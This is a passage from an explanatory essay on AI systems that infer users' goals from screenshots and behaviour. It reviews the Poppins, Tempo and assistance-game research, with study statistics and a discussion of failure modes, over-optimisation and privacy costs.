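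Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to language models. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant completed it. This would give the assistant a reason to ask clarifying questions, but its reward would again depend on how the judge reads a written description.

### Guessing a goal from one screenshot

Lam and colleagues use a language model to infer the goal without calculating any probabilities. Their prompt instructs the model to consider, before writing an objective, what kind of work is on the screen, how far along it is, who the audience might be, what the finished work should look like and how the user might react to help. The objective guides both the generation and ranking of candidates.

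They tested this in two studies. In the first, 14 people captured their browser windows over three days, and a script chose five captures from each person, 70 in all. In the second, 205 people recruited online each uploaded two screenshots from moments when they might want help from an AI, 410 in all. Participants rated the inferred objectives from −3 to +3. They also compared pairs of outputs that the same model produced from the same screenshot, one with an objective and one without.

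| | 14 people | 205 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 2.04 | 1.92 |
| Average usefulness | 2.18 | 2.06 |
| Rated "accurate" or "very accurate" | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Preferred the advisers generated with an objective | 85.7% | 70.5% |
| Preferred the tool designs generated with an objective | 73.2% | 66.3% |
| Preferred the feedback generated with an objective | 71.4% | 66.1% |

One participant submitted a draft handbook for teaching assistants with an unresolved comment asking for a clearer description of their role. When given no objective, the model designed a tool for learning about different courses, which suited the handbook but did not address the comment. When given the objective "Enhance TA role description", it designed a tool that added concrete examples of the role.

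Both studies probably overstate how well the method would work in ordinary use. The script in the first study kept only captures that were suitable for AI help and showed enough of the task, and participants in the second chose their own moments. In the second study, the system also generated its outputs from the goal that each participant had picked as most important, so the participants' preferences show the benefit of an inferred goal that the user has confirmed, which is easier to achieve than the benefit of an unconfirmed guess.

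To pick that goal, participants saw the three inferred objectives with the highest weights, in random order, and could write their own instead. They chose one of the three in 97.8% of cases. As Lam and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean the system was 97.8% accurate, because clicking a suggestion is easier than writing a goal. Some participants may have picked the least bad of the three.

| Choice of most important goal | Share of cases |
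|---|---|
| Objective with the highest weight | 42.9% |
| Second highest | 29.5% |
| Third highest | 25.4% |
| Participant's own | 2.2% |

If participants had clicked at random, they would have chosen each of the three suggestions about 33% of the time, so the weights carry some information, but not much. By default, Poppins pursues the objective with the highest weight. For 57.1% of these screenshots, that objective wasn't the goal the participant considered most important, even though participants usually rated it as an accurate description of something they wanted.

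In a third study, 17 people used Poppins on their own writing for an hour. On average, they rated the overall quality of help from its simulated advisers at 2.0 and help from an ordinary chatbot at 1.41. This difference was statistically significant, but those in usefulness, relevance and control were not. Lam and colleagues noticed that participants quickly confirmed the inferred goals unless the goals were clearly wrong. Some participants said aloud that they wanted to change something but then did not.

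They worry that such suggestions could steer people towards problems a language model can easily help with, or towards visible output instead of private reflection. One participant said she had started with no goals and that Poppins "actually gave me goals". She thought some of these goals matched what she wanted, though they may have come from Poppins.

If people accept most suggestions, their acceptance is weak evidence that the system has inferred their goal correctly. Suppose a system is 60% sure of a goal, and users accept 95% of correct suggestions and 70% of incorrect ones. An acceptance should raise its confidence only to 67%, and a rejection should lower it to 20%. Lam and colleagues suggest occasionally pausing the system so that users have to enter their own objectives.

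### Building long-term goals with the user

A full recording of a task shows what a single screenshot leaves out, but even that doesn't always reveal the user's goal. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) gave two people full recordings of tasks on phones and websites and asked them to describe the user's goal. Their descriptions matched the actual goal 76% of the time for phones and 80% for websites. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models, managed 44% to 59%.

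The human errors are more informative. The two people agreed in 94% of the phone tasks, so when they missed the real goal, they must usually have made the same wrong guess. For example, when a user wanted to turn on the Wi-Fi and found it already on, the recording showed only someone opening the settings. Even a better model couldn't recover the goal from that recording, but the user could state it in a few words.

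*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to long-term goals. Someone who researches schools in another city may want a stable home for her growing family, or to leave a place where she no longer belongs. The paper's system, Tempo, therefore proposes goals and lets the user rewrite them.

The user first answers twelve questions about her roles, routines, worries and priorities. Tempo then takes screenshots as she works and groups their contents into actions, the actions into recurring activities, and the activities into "strivings", or pursuits that a person keeps returning to. She can rewrite, merge, move or remove entries, and Tempo has to preserve these edits in later rounds. In one case, Tempo interpreted a set of messages as an attempt to become more visible among other researchers, when the user was only doing paperwork. She removed that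 activity, and Tempo reorganised the goals that depended on it.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and then rated its goals without knowing which of three versions had produced them:

| | Full system | No self-description | No self-description or layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals rated 1 or higher for accuracy (−3 to +3) | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| Average number of goals per person | 4.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 |
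| How far the goals reflected what mattered to the person, not just what she happened to do (−3 to +3) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

All three versions described people's behaviour about equally accurately. The layers made the set of goals more representative of the person's life. The self-description improved the ratings of individual goals but also caused some confident mistakes, such as the claim that one participant was changing careers to become a software engineer.

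The full system's accuracy averaged 1.25, lower than in either of Lam and colleagues' studies. The participants and questions differed, but long-term goals are probably also harder to infer than the purpose of the current task.

When people could open a goal and see the activities beneath it, 93% thought Tempo's reasoning was transparent enough, compared with 43% when they saw only the goals and raw screenshots. However, the two views showed goals from different versions of Tempo, so the goals themselves may explain some of the difference.

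Sapkota and colleagues acknowledge that a week is too short to show whether the goals are stable. They tested whether people recognised their goals, not whether a system that knew those goals gave them better help. Several participants accepted goals without checking the evidence because they liked what Tempo had written about them. People often read vague, flattering descriptions as uniquely true of themselves, so a user who recognises herself in a goal hasn't necessarily confirmed it.

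### If the model of the user is wrong

These methods all depend on assumptions about how people reveal their goals. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that inverse reward design assumes the written reward produces nearly the best behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. If Alice's reward was already bad in her garden, the robot will draw the wrong conclusions from it. A system that assumes people act in their own interest would likewise conclude that the party guest who emptied the bowl of chips wanted more.

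The best reply is to learn how people behave instead of assuming that they are rational. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several simulated builders with real ones:

| Builder working alone | House completed after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 95% |
| Simulation that maximises reward | 79% | 100% |
| Simulation that imitates people | 9% | 71% |
| Simulation that combines imitation with planning | 26% | 91% |

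The simulation that maximised reward built far too fast and predicted people's individual actions badly. The combined simulation behaved much more like a person, and assistants trained with it also worked best with other simulated builders. This required only 18 recorded sessions from five people. But a house made of blocks is a much simpler goal than most, and nobody has comparable recordings for everything Mary might want.

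A system can also become too confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose it doubles the odds that Mary wants more of a certain kind of clip each time one plays to the end. Starting from even odds, it reaches 1,024 to 1 after ten clips. But if she left the video app running while she made dinner, all ten clips played for the same reason and give the system hardly any information about what she wants.

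No amount of evidence can support a goal that the system has ruled out, because the goal's probability is zero and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the possible rewards include something close to the true one. A system can reserve some probability for "none of these" and consult the user when none of its goals predicts her behaviour well. The poor predictions show that the system is missing something, but they don't identify what it is.

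Assistance games also assume that the goal stays the same. Suppose the evidence favours help with Mary's prose by 1,000 to 1 when she switches to her diagram, and everything she does from then on is four times as likely if she wants help with the diagram. The system needs to see five actions before the diagram becomes the more likely goal. If it allows a 5% chance before each action that she has changed her goal, it needs only two, but it will sometimes abandon her real goal when she is briefly distracted.

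### If the system pursues its guess too hard

An inferred goal becomes an objective when a system optimises for it, so a strong search can exploit its errors. Poppins is exposed to this risk because it pursues only one of the objectives it infers. Lam and colleagues noticed that the candidates it selected expressed the objective strongly but weren't necessarily better in general. People still tended to prefer outputs selected from larger pools, choosing them in about 60% of comparisons, but in the online study, going from 10 candidates to 100 improved the win rate by only 3.5%. There was no sign of harm at 100 candidates, but participants judged the outputs in a short study and most never used them for their work.

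One remedy is to weigh each possible goal by its probability. Suppose Poppins is 60% sure that Mary wants clarity and 40% sure that she wants help with her evaluation. One piece of advice is worth 10 for clarity and nothing for the evaluation, while another is worth 7 for either. If Poppins pursues only the more likely goal, it will choose the first. If it weighs both goals, the first is worth 6 on average and the second 7, so it will choose the second.

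This protects Mary only if her real goal is among those the system considers. Even then, the example with lava shows that averaging can still lead to a disaster. Planning for the worst case is safer but may rule out nearly everything useful. It makes most sense for actions the user can't undo. For a draft that Mary can reject, the system can act on its best guess, provided it treats her rejection as evidence and doesn't just generate more of the same.

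### The costs of watching and asking

A system has to observe people to infer their goals, and the inferences can be more sensitive than the observations. Sapkota and colleagues note that a screenshot captures one moment, whereas Tempo's record combines weeks of behaviour into an account of someone's motives. They recommend protecting this record as carefully as a password. Someone could also feed the system misleading material to change what it infers.

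Tempo stores its records on the user's computer, deletes screenshots that contain things like card numbers, and lets people exclude applications or pause the recording. These measures help, but Tempo still sends data to a language model in the cloud, and the researchers didn't measure how much private material the filters removed. The pause button doesn't help people who forget that the system is running, as one participant did. Other participants changed their behaviour because they knew they were being recorded. One worked harder than usual and another blocked WhatsApp for the week, so Tempo's records partly reflected how they wanted to appear.

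The simplest reply is to observe less. Poppins captures a window only when the user clicks a button, so the user can check what is on the screen first. But the less a system observes, the more goals will fit the evidence, and the more it will have to ask the user.

Questions take time and attention. Poppins takes one to three minutes to produce a result, and changing its objective takes several clicks, which may be why participants so often left the objective unchanged. Two of Tempo's 14 users preferred the plain view with screenshots, one because it took fewer clicks. Participants also found it hard to correct a goal they knew was wrong. One said, "I don't really know what the goal is myself", and asked for a few alternatives to choose from.

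Offering the user alternatives makes a question easier to answer, but also makes it easier to accept a goal without thinking. A reasonable compromise is for the system to ask only when the answer could change what it does, and to let the user answer in her own words before showing her any suggestions. If Mary would get the same advice whether she wanted clarity or a stronger narrative, the system doesn't need to ask which she meant.
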